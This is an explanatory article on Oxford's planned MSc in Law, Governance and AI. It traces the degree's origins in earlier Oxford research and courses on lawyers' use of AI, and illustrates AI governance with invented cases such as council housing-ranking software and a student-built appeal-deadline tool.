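# Oxford's MSc in Law, Governance and AI

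## What the degree is and the terms needed to discuss it

The MSc in Law, Governance and AI is a master's degree that the University of Oxford plans to teach from the 2027–28 academic year. Some official pages spell out "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The Faculty of Law and the Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR) will run the degree together. Students will attend full-time and in person for 12 months, studying law, politics and regulation alongside some practical computing. Each department supplies one director. Rebecca Williams, Professor of Public Law and Criminal Law, works on law and technology, including the use of algorithms in decision-making. Ben Ansell, Professor of Comparative Democratic Institutions, is a political scientist whose research includes education, housing, inequality and democracy.

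Oxford's Faculty of Law and DPIR announced the MSc on 6 August 2026 in closely matching notices, the Faculty's *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc* and DPIR's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc*. Both notices quote both directors, and each department put its own professor first. Oxford University's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) appeared on the University's main news pages on 14 October.

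The plan was public before August. By November 2025 DPIR had posted a notice, *Help shape a new MSc programme in Politics, Law and AI*, which described a "proposed MSc" and invited professionals, academics, students and employers to fill in a five-minute survey. The Faculty of Law made the same appeal in *The Faculty of Law needs your opinions on a new MSc*, which called the degree "Law, Politics, and AI". The departments described the exercise as market research, and they evidently had not settled on a title.

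In the August headlines, "launch" means an announcement. No student has started the course, and on 6 August nobody could yet apply for it. Both notices say the departments expect their first students in 2027–28. The law faculty's course page, *Lead the governance of AI*, also describes the date as expected, while DPIR's page, *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI*, says the first cohort will arrive that year. The cautious wording is the better guide because the course does not yet exist.

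### A taught master's degree at Oxford

In Britain a master's degree sits between a bachelor's degree, which most students take first, and a doctorate. It usually takes one year full-time or two years part-time, according to *What is a Masters degree?* by the careers service Prospects. "MSc" stands for Master of Science, though this course is in law and politics. British universities have no agreed definitions of master's titles, and Oxford awards the MSc in the social sciences as well as the natural sciences.

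The more important distinction is between taught and research degrees. On a taught degree, students mostly take courses set by the university, with lectures, seminars and assignments, and often finish with a dissertation or project. On a research degree, they spend most of their time on a single investigation under a supervisor, and examiners judge the resulting thesis. The *Master's Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) describes the usual pattern for British universities. It was published by the Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education, which advises them on standards. A specialised taught master's consists mainly of structured teaching, often with a third or more devoted to a project. In England it normally requires at least 180 credits, the units many universities use to measure the volume of study, with at least 150 at master's level. The statement is guidance without regulatory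 force, so universities decide the content of their own degrees.

Oxford offers both taught and research MSc degrees, and the MSc in Law, Governance and AI is a taught one. According to Oxford University's *Taught courses*, students on an ordinary taught MSc take a mixture of core and optional modules, and tutors assess them mostly on assignments, in many cases including a dissertation of 10,000 to 15,000 words. Written examinations are less common. The new degree differs from this pattern in that a group project is central to it. For an MSc by Research, which Oxford University's *Research courses* describes, the student submits a thesis and defends it in an oral examination. The doctorate, which Oxford calls a DPhil and most other universities a PhD, works in the same way on a larger scale and takes three to four years full-time.

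QAA also distinguishes degrees that deepen knowledge of a subject from degrees that prepare people for a particular profession, but accepts that a single degree can do both. The MSc seems to do both. It is open to people who want to go on to academic research, but the departments also designed it for practising lawyers, civil servants and regulators, and mentors from industry will advise the student teams. Oxford does not present it as a qualification to practise law.

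The MSc lasts twelve months, the upper end of the nine to twelve months typical of Oxford's full-time taught courses. Oxford warns applicants that many of its taught courses are shorter than those elsewhere and so "intensive and fast-paced". On this one, lawyers new to programming and data analysts new to law will have only a year to learn each other's fields.

A student on the course will belong to both the department, which does the academic work, and a college, one of 43 small communities of students and staff from many subjects. According to Oxford University's *How we are run*, the University admits and supervises postgraduates, sets and marks the examinations and awards the degrees, while the colleges provide housing, meals, libraries and pastoral care. The University therefore accepts postgraduates first, and the colleges then select from those it has accepted.

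For undergraduates, the colleges are also responsible for tutorials, which are small-group teaching. The department teaches graduate students, and Oxford University's *What is an Oxford college?* says that course content is the same whichever college they join. The college provides contact with people from other fields, often a room to rent, and a staff adviser the student can turn to for help outside the department.

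Law and DPIR share the departmental role in the MSc. A committee on which they have equal representation will oversee admissions, teaching and assessment, so, on paper at least, neither can outvote the other.

### What AI governance covers

AI governance means the laws, rules, institutions and practices by which societies and organisations steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. It includes regulation, such as a statute that bans some use of AI, but also a hospital's internal rule about which staff may rely on a diagnostic program, or a company's practice of testing a system before selling it. Oxford already teaches the subject in this broad sense elsewhere. In one module of its Professional Master's programme, students assess how different parts of the world regulate AI and compare how organisations govern it internally. Ansell also takes a broad view in the DPIR announcement,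 where he lists how societies make decisions, how institutions respond to change and how democracies stay accountable, and calls these "fundamentally questions of governance."

The phrase can mislead, because the MSc covers both how public bodies govern AI and how they use AI to govern. Both can happen in one case. Suppose an English council, the elected body that runs local services, has 1,000 households on its waiting list and 100 homes to let in a year. It buys software from a company to score every household, and a housing officer offers the homes to those at the top of the ranking. A family of five lives in a damp two-room flat and, under the council's own published rules, ought to be near the top. The software ranks the family 640th, and the council sends a letter refusing them a home.

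Here the council is governing with AI. AI governance is whatever should have prevented the mistake or can now correct it: the law that binds councils, the terms of the contract with the company, and the instructions to officers on when to check a score against the file.

How hard the mistake is to find depends on how the software works. In the simplest version, council staff write rules that assign points for problems such as overcrowding and damp, and an officer can find out what went wrong by reading the list and adding up the points. Much modern software does not use rules written by staff that an officer can check this way.

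Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it follows. Developers supply many past examples, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs closely match those examples. The finished model can then handle new cases.

In the housing case, the examples might be ten years of applications, each with the officer's decision. If officers tended to overlook a certain kind of family, the model will probably reproduce the habit, and nobody will be able to find it in any line of the program.

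A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With further training it can answer questions, summarise documents and write prose and computer code, though it can also produce fluent sentences that are false. Products such as ChatGPT use models of this kind.

The council might use one to summarise the letters and medical notes that families attach to their forms. If the summary of this family's letter left out the damp, or gave the flat a third room, the officer would be working from a fluent but wrong description.

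### Three questions about one refusal

In its October story, Oxford University named accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility among the hardest questions that AI raises, and contrasted them with technological ones. The departments' own list adds fairness and democratic oversight, and has "public value" instead of "public benefit". The law faculty's course page uses all of these terms without defining them, presumably because they are ordinary words. But people easily switch between them, even though they raise quite separate questions about the refused family.

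Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The family asks the council why it was refused. If the council replies that the software placed the household 640th, it has reported the result without justifying it. A justification would explain how the council's rules apply to the family's circumstances. With a machine-learning model, the officer may be unable to give one, either because the model contains no readable rule or because the company keeps its workings secret.

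An explanation alone also does not meet the definition of accountability. Suppose the council sends the family a full and candid account of the error but leaves the refusal in place. The council is accountable only if somebody (a more senior officer, the elected councillors, a court) can demand the account and then overturn the decision or penalise those who made it. It must first be clear who owes the explanation. The officer followed the ranking, a manager chose the software and the company built it, and each can blame one of the others. The council is the natural place to start because the refusal was its decision, though it may know less about the score than the company does.

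Public benefit is the gain to the public from a use of AI, after subtracting its costs and harms. It also includes who receives the gain. Suppose officers used to take four months to rank the households by hand and wrongly passed over 30 a year, and that with the software the ranking takes a week and the number falls to 20. On those figures, the council makes fewer mistakes and decides sooner, even though this family had a bad experience. The council has to weigh these gains against the price of the software and the hours staff spend on complaints about it.

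The software may also change who is affected by mistakes. Suppose the 30 old mistakes fell on all sorts of households, but 18 of the 20 new ones fall on families who filled in the form in their second language. There are fewer mistakes in total, but those families are probably worse off than before. Someone who counts only the total will call the software a success, while someone who thinks a public service owes each group a fair chance may not. Counting more errors won't settle their disagreement, because it is about what should count as a benefit.

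Finally, a person or organisation is legally responsible for a harm if the law requires them to compensate for it or punishes them for it. Suppose the family spends another winter in the flat, a child's asthma gets worse, and the parents pay for extra heating and medicine. The law would determine whether the council, the company or neither must compensate them. Legal responsibility and accountability can each exist without the other. The council might explain itself fully, move the family to the top of the list and still owe no money, because the law does not require compensation for every official mistake. The company might have to refund the council for faulty software without ever having to explain anything to the family. Punishment would normally require something worse than an honest error, such as a manager knowingly hiding that the scores were wrong. Legal responsibility also does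 not depend on whether the software benefits the public overall. A court could order the council to compensate this family even if the software cut the number of wrongly refused households by a third that year.

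## 2019 to 2026: the Oxford research and teaching that came first

The MSc grew out of research on what was stopping English lawyers from using AI in their own work. Researchers from across Oxford studied this from 2019 to 2021 in a project called "Unlocking the Potential of Artificial Intelligence for English Law". The project received £1.2 million from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of social science that is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

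The case for spending the money was largely economic. Large companies can choose which country's law governs their contracts, so English legal services are an export. Small businesses and private citizens have to use the domestic system and pay its prices. The Oxford Faculty of Law made both points in its description of the project. It added that the legal system limits what politicians can do, and that badly handled AI could threaten "governance generally". This concern was a minor theme in 2019, but it is close to the subject of the MSc.

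When the University of Oxford announced the award, it named Law, Economics, Social Policy, Computer Science, Education and the Saïd Business School as participants, but not Politics. The outside partners included the law firms Slaughter and May and Allen & Overy, the Law Society (the professional body for solicitors), the information company Thomson Reuters and the start-up LexSnap. The researchers planned to study new business models for law firms, the use of AI in settling disputes, software for legal reasoning, and how training in Britain compared with training in the United States, Hong Kong and Singapore. The University called research on training the "fulcrum" of the programme. The team would find out what lawyers needed to learn about technology and what programmers needed to learn about law, then develop courses to teach it.

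*Unlocking the Potential of AI for English Law Launch Conference* (Armour and Parnham, 2019) reports on the two-day event that opened the project in March 2019. Several speakers said that lawyers had barely begun to use AI. Some expected lawyers and computer scientists to work together far more often, with some difficulty, because law is full of ambiguity and scientists want precision. The organisers therefore heard the main idea behind their later teaching before they had done most of their research.

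Many of the same people are now involved in the MSc. John Armour, a professor of law and finance, led the project and is now Dean of the Faculty of Law. Rebecca Williams was one of its investigators and now co-directs the degree. Oxford Faculty of Law's *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence* lists among the advisory board's members Richard Susskind, a writer on legal technology who spoke at the 2019 launch, and Shruti Ajitsaria, through whom Allen & Overy took part in the research. This gives the degree continuity, but the people who identified a need for such teaching are largely the people now offering it, so their findings are not independent evidence of demand.

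### The survey of solicitors

One team in the project tried to measure how much solicitors, the lawyers who advise clients directly, were using LawTech (digital technology for providing legal services). Mari Sako of the Saïd Business School, Armour and Richard Parnham sent a questionnaire to 10,000 solicitors in England and Wales, whom the Law Society had picked at random. The survey ran from November 2019 to January 2020, according to the Law Gazette, and 353 people completed it, a response rate of about 3.5%.

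Few of the respondents used AI. Legal Cheek's *Number of lawyers using AI tech remains low, Oxford Uni research finds* reported that 27% had used it for legal research, 16% for due diligence (checking a company's documents before a deal) and 12% for sifting documents in litigation. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in law firms, and most of the others in-house for companies or other organisations.

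Training was also scarce. In the previous three years, 38% of respondents had spent at least a day learning a particular software package, but only 12% had received that much training in the legal issues raised by AI and other technology. About nine in ten expected to need some technology training in the next three years, with 71% naming data analytics, 65% the legal issues and 48% the ethical issues. Half said an outside provider was their first choice for this training, while 29% chose their employer and 22% preferred to teach themselves.

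Legal Futures' *Don't believe the hype* reported that the researchers made "no claim to the representativeness of our sample". Solicitors who answered a questionnaire about technology were probably more interested in it than those who ignored it. If so, the true demand for training was lower than the nine in ten reported. The same bias makes the finding of low use more believable, since enthusiasts would have pushed that figure up.

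Artificial Lawyer's *‘Tech Will Boost Productivity, We’re Just Not Using It’* (2020) also raised the problem that nobody could tell what sort of firms the 353 came from. A solicitor who handles house sales in a small town has no use for software that reviews company mergers, so if she answers "no" to a question about it, her answer isn't evidence about her skills.

Sako and her colleagues also found that people who had already received technology training were more likely to want more. Training seemed to help lawyers recognise what else they needed to learn, so the researchers feared that the gap between trained and untrained solicitors would widen. The pattern could also arise because solicitors who like technology seek out training both before and after a survey, and a single questionnaire cannot separate the two explanations.

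The solicitors gave these answers almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures describe the market the Oxford team was responding to when it designed its courses. They are of little use for judging the market MSc graduates will enter.

### Sixteen interviews and five gaps

Another team in the project interviewed 19 people in the business, in 16 interviews, to find out why lawyers leave a tool unused. Janeček, Williams and Keep drew on these interviews in their 2021 article, *Education for the Provision of Technologically Enhanced Legal Services*. Václav Janeček was then a research fellow in law and technology at Oxford, and Ewart Keep was a professor of education.

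The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020 and lasted 45 to 90 minutes each. They were semi-structured, so the interviewer had a list of topics but could follow up on anything interesting. The interviewees came from nine large or medium-sized law firms, three legal technology companies, a legal publisher, a law library and the Bar (barristers). They included no clients and nobody from a small law firm, a regulator or a government department.

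The researchers hypothesised that lawyers made little use of advanced technology partly because they lacked certain knowledge and skills, and they found five such gaps.

They called the first "mindset understanding", or knowing how the other profession thinks. A lawyer who says "you can't do this" usually means the law forbids it, while a programmer means it won't work. Lawyers also care about how someone reached a decision, whereas programmers mostly care whether the result meets the specification. In the case of the family refused a home, a programmer might be satisfied once the software ranked the family correctly, but a lawyer would still ask whether the council had followed a fair procedure.

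Lawyers also needed to think of their work as data. Law firms produce many contracts, emails and memoranda, but their staff seldom store them in a form that software can use. Many documents are filed under "other" or not labelled at all. Software can easily fail to recognise that three slightly different names refer to the same company, and good legal prose often varies its wording.

In the research, "agile systems and design thinking" meant a set of habits. The lawyer sees that one client's problem belongs to a class of similar problems, describes the class precisely enough for software to handle, builds a rough version and improves it after it fails. Interviewees thought lawyers were bad at this because they had spent their careers avoiding mistakes. One pointed out that qualified lawyers had not been beginners at anything for a long time.

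The fourth gap was commercial awareness. Clients usually ask for cheaper work rather than for technology, and somebody has to judge whether a tool will repay the cost of the staff, data and licences it needs. Finally, lawyers needed to know the law and ethics of digital technology itself, including data protection, liability for faulty software, and the many questions the law has not settled.

Programming was not on the list. Most interviewees discussed whether lawyers should learn to code, and those who discussed it agreed that lawyers need not. However, the paper added that a lawyer who marks up a client's letter in different colours is already sorting facts into categories, which is an early step in designing software. It called for lawyers to do this sorting with a computer in mind, but found no general need for them to be expert in a programming language.

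The article gives little detail about how the researchers got from the transcripts to the five gaps. They read the interviews alongside the literature on future skills and their experience of teaching their own first course. They do not describe a coding procedure, in which researchers label passages of a transcript by fixed rules so that others can check whether they would reach the same result. They also do not say how they chose the 19 people.

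They point out that their list resembles earlier ones, including lists from studies of American lawyers and the British construction industry, and take this as a sign that the findings fit a wider trend. Another possibility is that managers in most industries will mention creativity, flexibility and commercial sense when asked what their staff lack.

Interviews like these are good for finding obstacles that the author of a questionnaire would not have thought to ask about, such as the mislabelled folder. They cannot show how common an obstacle is, or that removing it would lead firms to use more AI. The interviews also contain a rival explanation, which is that some firms apparently found it cheaper to give work to junior lawyers than to develop software. A course will not change that. One interviewee said it was hard to know whether a training gap existed until the profession had widely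 adopted AI, and the others reportedly seemed to agree.

Janeček and his co-authors also chose to study how AI changes the work of lawyers, not how it changes the law. The MSc is largely about the law and public institutions, so the study is relevant to only part of what it will teach.

### The teaching they proposed, and a student's reply

The paper uses its interviewees' term "Legal Technologist" for a person who has filled all five gaps and can translate between lawyers and programmers. It suggests that the five areas would stay useful long enough to be taught as a package, probably at graduate level, to people with a background in law or computer science. Universities would supply the theory and teaching expertise, law and technology firms would bring practical problems, and team projects would be an important part of the teaching. Knowledge that dates quickly, such as how to use a particular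 product, would go into short courses that lawyers could take throughout their careers.

The study behind the MSc did not recommend a master's degree, although its authors allowed that this might change. They wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the package should be a degree. They did not know how many employers would want such graduates, and expected most people to pick up the skills gradually through professional training.

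A working-paper version had come out in May 2020, and Chris Ireland, a law student, soon published a response through the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). Ireland had worked as a freelance web developer and spent six months in the innovation department of a large London firm. He agreed with much of the paper, especially its support for practical projects, but thought it took an outsider's view of LawTech. In his experience, the senior lawyers who talked most about AI were repeating what clients wanted to hear about, and took no part in building the systems.

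Ireland would have added basic computer science to the Solicitors Qualifying Examination, the test that new solicitors take. If every junior lawyer understood simple logic, decision trees and database queries, firms would not need a specialist to spot where technology could help. He also doubted that many students wanted the specialist's job. Those he knew wanted to become solicitors, possibly because the pay and prospects were better. He thought an experienced solicitor who retrained would make a stronger Legal Technologist than a new graduate.

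This is one person's view of the students he happened to meet. But the researchers had interviewed employers about the skills they lacked, and had not covered Ireland's question of whether anyone would want the resulting job. His argument also favours training for working lawyers over a degree for people starting out. The MSc is open to both groups, but only to those who can spend a year in Oxford full-time.

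### The Law and Computer Science course

Oxford had already taught the first group of students on its Law and Computer Science course by the time the working paper appeared. The course began in October 2019 as an option within existing master's degrees, led by Williams and Tom Melham, a professor of computer science. It took 12 students from each discipline, and more applied than it could accept, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty launches new option in Law and Computer Science* (2019). Excess demand for 24 places is weak evidence of demand for a whole degree, but it suggests that students interested in both fields were less rare than Ireland thought.

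Williams and Janeček describe the course week by week in a 2022 book chapter (*LawTech Education*). It ran from October to March, with a long winter break, and had 16 two-hour sessions, each taught by at least one person from each department. Students heard introductory lectures and then worked in groups on problems that needed both kinds of knowledge.

The teaching followed three themes. The first three sessions introduced students to each other's disciplines and compared how people in each one think. Sessions four to seven covered the use of technology in legal practice, including to automate legal work and settle disputes. In sessions eight to fifteen, students examined how technology would affect a different area of law each week. The last session drew the themes together.

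The weekly legal topics are this course's closest link in content to the MSc. The 2021 slides *Tomorrow's Legal Teams*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, give examples: collusion between pricing algorithms, discrimination by hiring software, the liability of those behind autonomous machines, and judicial review of decisions made with algorithms (where a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully). Half of the sessions therefore dealt with how the law should respond to technology, even though the interview study had not covered that subject.

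Alongside the classes, students built a LawTech product in teams of six, three from each discipline. In the first year, every team used smart contracts, which are programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement, for example by releasing a payment once goods arrive. They run on a blockchain, a record that many computers hold in matching copies so that no one party can alter it unnoticed. From the second year, teams could instead choose natural language processing, software that works with ordinary written or spoken language.

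Teachers kept the projects on schedule through six extra sessions. In the first, students learned about the technology and the tools for managing shared work. They then pitched an idea and received comments, submitted a timetable, reported on their progress, rehearsed, and presented the product as if asking investors for money. From the second year, a panel of mentors from law firms, consultancies and other businesses advised the teams throughout. Stuart Hopper, who chairs the mentors, and Melham are now on the MSc's advisory board.

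In March 2021, five teams presented online to more than thirty people from universities and industry, according to *Law and Computer Science* (2021) from Oxford's Department of Computer Science. One team had built a tool to summarise partnership agreements, another a way to check that luxury goods were genuine, and a third a privacy-preserving Covid contact-tracing app for venues. The number of teams has since grown to eight.

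Williams and Janeček report that students were graded on two 3,000-word essays, written in the Easter vacation, and not on the investor pitch. One essay was about the common themes and the automation of law, and the other examined a problem such as algorithmic discrimination across two or three areas of law. Students could therefore try something ambitious in the pitch and fail without hurting their marks, but the essays could not measure how well they had worked together.

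### One project: finding contradictions in a contract

ContraVerse is one of the student products listed on the course's web page, *Law and Computer Science*, from Oxford's Department of Computer Science. It uses a specially tuned large language model to look for subtle contradictions within a contract. The Department gives no further detail of the design, but an invented contract will show what such a tool has to do and why building one takes both lawyers and computer scientists.

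Suppose a clinic hires a company to store its patients' records. Clause 7 of the contract requires the company to delete a record within 30 days if the clinic asks. Clause 84, in a schedule about backups that somebody else drafted, requires the company to keep every record for 12 months. Each clause is sensible alone, but if the clinic asks the company to delete a recent record, the company cannot obey both. Searching the contract for "delete" will not find the conflict, because clause 84 doesn't contain that word.

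The tool therefore has to compare clauses by meaning. A contract with 100 clauses has 100 × 99 ÷ 2, or 4,950, possible pairs. No lawyer will check them all, but software can run each pair through the model to check whether a company could comply with both clauses. If the model wrongly flags just 1% of the pairs, the lawyer has to find the real contradiction among about 50 false warnings.

Legal knowledge helps to shorten the list. Contracts often include a clause saying that the main text overrides the schedules. If this one does, clause 7 takes precedence and the conflict may already be resolved. Words such as "subject to clause 7" can have a similar effect. Law students know to look for these devices and can prepare examples of real and merely apparent contradictions for tuning the model. The computer scientists decide how to divide the document, which pairs to compare, and how to count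 errors.

The underlying task is called natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) built a collection of 607 contracts annotated for this task and found that the models of the time failed badly. Exceptions were part of the difficulty. For example, a clause may seem to forbid the company to share records at all, but the words "except with its insurers" allow it to share them with insurers. Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers have devised harder tests. For *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), they added contradictions to more than 7,500 real contracts to test how well modern models reason about law. A student team could test its own tool in the same way, by planting contradictions in a contract and counting how many the tool finds.

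The Department publishes no results of this kind for ContraVerse. The project's listing shows what a mixed team attempted, but people outside the course can't tell from it how well the tool worked.

### How well the course worked

The evidence about the course as a whole is similar. Williams and Janeček conclude that it succeeded in addressing the five gaps, and they match each gap to some part of the teaching. This matching shows that they designed the course to fill the gaps, but to show that the course filled them, they would need to measure what students could do before and after it, preferably with a comparison group who had not taken it.

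They surveyed students at the start and end of the first year but published only a selection of comments. Several students wrote that they understood their own subject better after explaining it to people from the other one. Another said the differences in language and method were the worst part of the group work because they made it hard to agree, but saw learning to handle them as part of the training. The teachers thought the practical project was at least as important as the classes, and probably more important. The University shortlisted the course for a Vice-Chancellor's Education Award in 2022.

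This evidence makes it likely that the students enjoyed the course and found the teamwork useful, but an employer cannot tell from it how much better these graduates are at working with programmers than other lawyers of the same age.

### Training for working lawyers and judges

In 2020 the Faculty of Law and the Department of Computer Science set up the Oxford LawTech Education Programme (OLTEP) for lawyers who had already left university. According to the Oxford team's 2021 slides, new entrants made up about 2% of the legal workforce, so a new course for students would change the profession slowly and miss most of the lawyers who would meet AI in the following decade.

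OLTEP started at the end of that year with a pilot, which the team designed after detailed interviews with its partners. These included Slaughter and May and the Government Legal Department, whose lawyers advise ministers and civil servants. The pilot had two online modules, one on digital literacy in a commercial law firm and the other on the use of algorithms in the public sector. Almost 700 people took part.

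By September 2026 OLTEP had taught more than 1,300 legal professionals, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Preparing lawyers for a tech-enhanced future* (2026). Oxford University Innovation, a company owned by the University, runs OLTEP as a consultancy business and puts the income back into the programme. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the participants came in the pilot phase and roughly 600 in the five and a half years after it. This is respectable for a specialised course, but slower growth than one would expect if lawyers everywhere were urgently looking for such training. Oxford University Innovation does not say how many participants changed the way they work.

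None of the modules leads to a degree. The main ones last ten weeks and combine recorded material, exercises and live sessions. They cover the computer science behind modern AI, how different countries regulate it, and digital ethics. A newer and narrower module, OLTEP Essentials, covers generative AI in law firms, particularly what happens to confidential client data when a lawyer enters it into such a tool.

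Oxford has also helped create a much larger course for the courts, *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*. UNESCO paid for it with support from the European Union, and the Faculty of Law developed it with the university's Saïd Business School and Blavatnik School of Government. The course opened in English on 27 April 2026, with French and Spanish versions planned for June, and is self-paced and takes about 18 hours, according to CCJ Academy's *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*.

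Exeter College (2026) described the course as free for up to 100,000 judges and judicial professionals in 100 countries. That is the number of places on offer, and the number of people who finish may be very different. The course includes a checklist for deciding how to use AI in courts. Ignacio Cofone, one of the academic directors, told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Oxford and UNESCO launch a free global course on AI*) that participants would consider when AI affects people's rights, who is accountable and what safeguards are needed. This short course is closer in subject to the MSc than most of OLTEP is, but it does not offer a year of study or a team project.

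### From computer science to politics

For some time the team behind the Law and Computer Science course was planning a full degree in that subject. The Department of Computer Science says on the course's page that the research group is "gathering evidence for a full MSc in Law and Computer Science". The degree Oxford announced in August 2026 pairs law with politics instead.

Oxford does not appear to have given a public reason for the change. In the Faculty of Law's August announcement, Williams says that nobody can understand the governance of AI through law, technology or politics alone. This supports including politics, but it applies just as well to computer science, whose department is not a partner in the degree.

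*Creating ‘bilingual’ thinkers*, an Oxford Faculty of Law article about Williams's teaching, comes closest to explaining why the planned partner changed, though it doesn't give the reason. It says the joint course's success "paved the way" for the MSc and that the new degree will work closely with DPIR's Centre for Advanced Social Science Methods, where computer scientists take part in social science research. Ben Ansell, the MSc's other director, runs the centre. This indicates that some of the degree's computing expertise will come from there.

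Because of this change, the earlier experience only partly applies to the MSc. The team projects, the mentors and many of the legal topics carry over. But in the Law and Computer Science course, a partner department supplied computer science students, who made up half of every team. The MSc will take applicants from any discipline, and its admissions committee will have to find people among them who can program. Oxford has spent six years teaching lawyers alongside computer scientists, and the MSc will add politics students who may have no training in either field.

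## August to December 2026: the announcement, the syllabus and the price

Ansell and Williams argue for the MSc from different starting points. Williams focuses mainly on the people she thinks AI governance needs, who are comfortable in several disciplines, know what to ask about accountability and public value, and can tackle practical problems as a team. Ansell focuses more on institutions, particularly how democracies can stay accountable when technology creates new kinds of power.

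On 6 August the two departments published identical statements from Williams but different versions of Ansell's. In the Faculty of Law's version, the degree combines "law, politics, governance and technical understanding". DPIR's version, in Oxford University's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders*, puts political science first, followed by law. DPIR addressed future policymakers and regulators, and its list of likely careers puts government first and law fifth. The Faculty of Law's list of suitable applicants begins with law graduates, practising lawyers and in-house lawyers. Only DPIR's announcement claims that demand for such professionals is growing, and it gives no figures.

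The directors' argument for a joint degree depends on an unstated assumption that specialists in different fields would misunderstand one another, and that someone has to know enough of each field to notice. Otherwise, even if no single discipline is enough to govern AI, a government could have a lawyer, a political scientist and a programmer work together. Hospitals staff operations this way without teaching surgeons to be anaesthetists.

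Suppose, for example, that the council's lawyer asks the developer why the software refused the family a home. The developer lists the factors that lowered the score most, including the family's postcode. Both think this answers the question, but the lawyer needed to know whether the council may lawfully count a postcode against a family, and the developer didn't know this mattered. The earlier Oxford interviews revealed similar misunderstandings, but only in the legal business, so the directors are relying on their own judgement about the public bodies DPIR has in mind.

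Oxford University said in October that some of the hardest questions about AI are not technological. The students still have to study computing, probably because a question of law or justice can depend on a technical fact. For example, whether the council can justify its refusal depends partly on whether anyone can find out how the model arrived at the score.

### Law, politics and computing

Oxford University has divided the compulsory part of the course into three "streams": one on law, governance and AI; one on computing; and the Capstone Project. Students also take electives.

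Students in the law and governance stream first learn to analyse regulation, interpret legal texts, and study how institutions work and make decisions. They then apply these methods to examples of AI in law, government and society, and compare how different countries try to govern the technology.

Institutional design is probably the least familiar of these methods to a lawyer. Suppose a government wants somebody to check housing software before councils use it. It could give the job to the councils, which know their own housing but would be checking their own purchases. A national regulator could build expertise and compare products, but might come to depend on the companies for information. Courts are independent, though they normally act only after something has gone wrong and somebody can afford to sue. A lawyer would ask which of these bodies has the power to do the job, and a political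 scientist would ask which has a reason to do it well.

Oxford also wants students to understand the political economy of AI, meaning how money and political power shape the technology and who gains from it. In the housing case, a student might look into how many companies sell such software and what it would cost a council to switch suppliers. If switching is very expensive, the supplier has little reason to expect the council to cancel, even if the contract allows it.

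The computing stream's subject is officially called computational social science, the use of data and computers to study society. It covers machine learning and large language models. Students will learn to turn legal and political problems into questions that a computer can help with, judge which methods suit them, and use existing tools critically.

Turning a problem into a computational question usually leaves part of the problem out. "Do tribunals treat people without lawyers fairly?" is a question about law and ethics. A computer can help with a narrower question: among people appealing against the same kind of decision, how much more often do those with a lawyer win? Suppose that 60% of people with a lawyer win and 40% of people without one do. The hearings may be unfair, or lawyers may turn down hopeless cases. A student needs some knowledge of legal practice to suspect that the two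 groups weren't comparable, and some statistics to investigate.

Some of the most useful technical knowledge requires no programming. Suppose a company tells a council that its software is 95% accurate at spotting fraudulent housing applications, meaning that it flags 95% of the fraudulent ones and clears 95% of the honest ones. The council receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 are fraudulent. The software flags 95 of those, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest applications. Of the 590 applications flagged, 84% are honest. A student can learn this calculation in an afternoon, and a council that doesn't do it may accuse hundreds of honest people.

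### The Capstone Project, with an invented example

In the Capstone Project, students will work in mixed-discipline teams. Each team will find a real problem in law, governance or society and build an AI or computational response to it. Oxford lists the stages as problem definition, research design, user-centred and inclusive design, technical development, testing, presentation and reflection. Tutors will comment on the work as it develops, and industry mentors will support the teams, much as they do on the Law and Computer Science course. The suggested topics are broader than on that course, and include public administration and regulation as well as legal practice.

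One suggested topic is access to justice, which means whether people can in practice use the law to protect their rights. All the people and figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose an advice charity tells a team of six students, two of whom can program, that many local people lose a disability benefit and never appeal, although those who do often win. The time limit for appealing is one month from the date on the decision letter. The team's first idea is a chatbot that writes appeals.

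To define the problem, the students go through the charity's notes on 200 people who didn't appeal. They find that 110 missed the deadline, 50 didn't know what evidence to send, and 40 decided against it. A chatbot that wrote excellent appeals wouldn't help people who miss the deadline, so the team drops the idea and decides to build a tool that reads a photograph of the letter and tells the person the last day they can appeal.

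At the research design stage, the students decide what would count as success before they build the tool. The charity gives them 400 old letters with the names removed, and they set 200 aside for testing, because testing the tool on the letters used to build it would not show whether it works on new ones. They also choose to compare the tool with a paper leaflet that explains how to find the deadline.

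User-centred design means watching how people use a product and changing it to suit them. Inclusive design means doing this with people designers tend to forget. The students ask a dozen of the charity's clients to try a rough version. Several photograph the letter in bad light. A blind man's screen reader skips the deadline because the team displayed the date as a picture. A woman assumes the month starts on the day the letter reached her. The students might not have thought of any of these problems themselves.

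Philippa Webb is a professor of public international law and directs the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. In *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* (2026), she observes that many AI tools never get beyond the pilot stage, and thinks that involving communities from the start could be the key to making them work.

For the technical development, the team uses a language model to find the date and the type of decision in the letter, because the letters vary too much for fixed rules. A few lines of ordinary code then calculate the deadline, because a language model's answer can sound confident even when the date is wrong. The law students supply the rule that the code follows, including what happens when the last day is a Sunday. If the model can't find a date, the tool shows the charity's phone number instead.

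Then the team tests the tool on 100 of the letters it had set aside. The tool gives the right deadline for 92, refers five people to the charity and gets three wrong. The programmers are pleased with an error rate of 3%, but the law students notice that two of the three wrong deadlines are too late. A person given too early a deadline has to hurry, but one given too late a deadline may lose the right to appeal. So the team changes the tool to give a deadline only when it finds the same date in two places in the letter.

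The students run the next test on the remaining 100 letters, since they have now studied the mistakes in the others. This time the tool gets 84 right, refers 15 people to the charity and gets one wrong, giving a date that is too early. If 60 people a week use the tool, its extra caution means the charity will have to deal with about nine of them itself instead of three.

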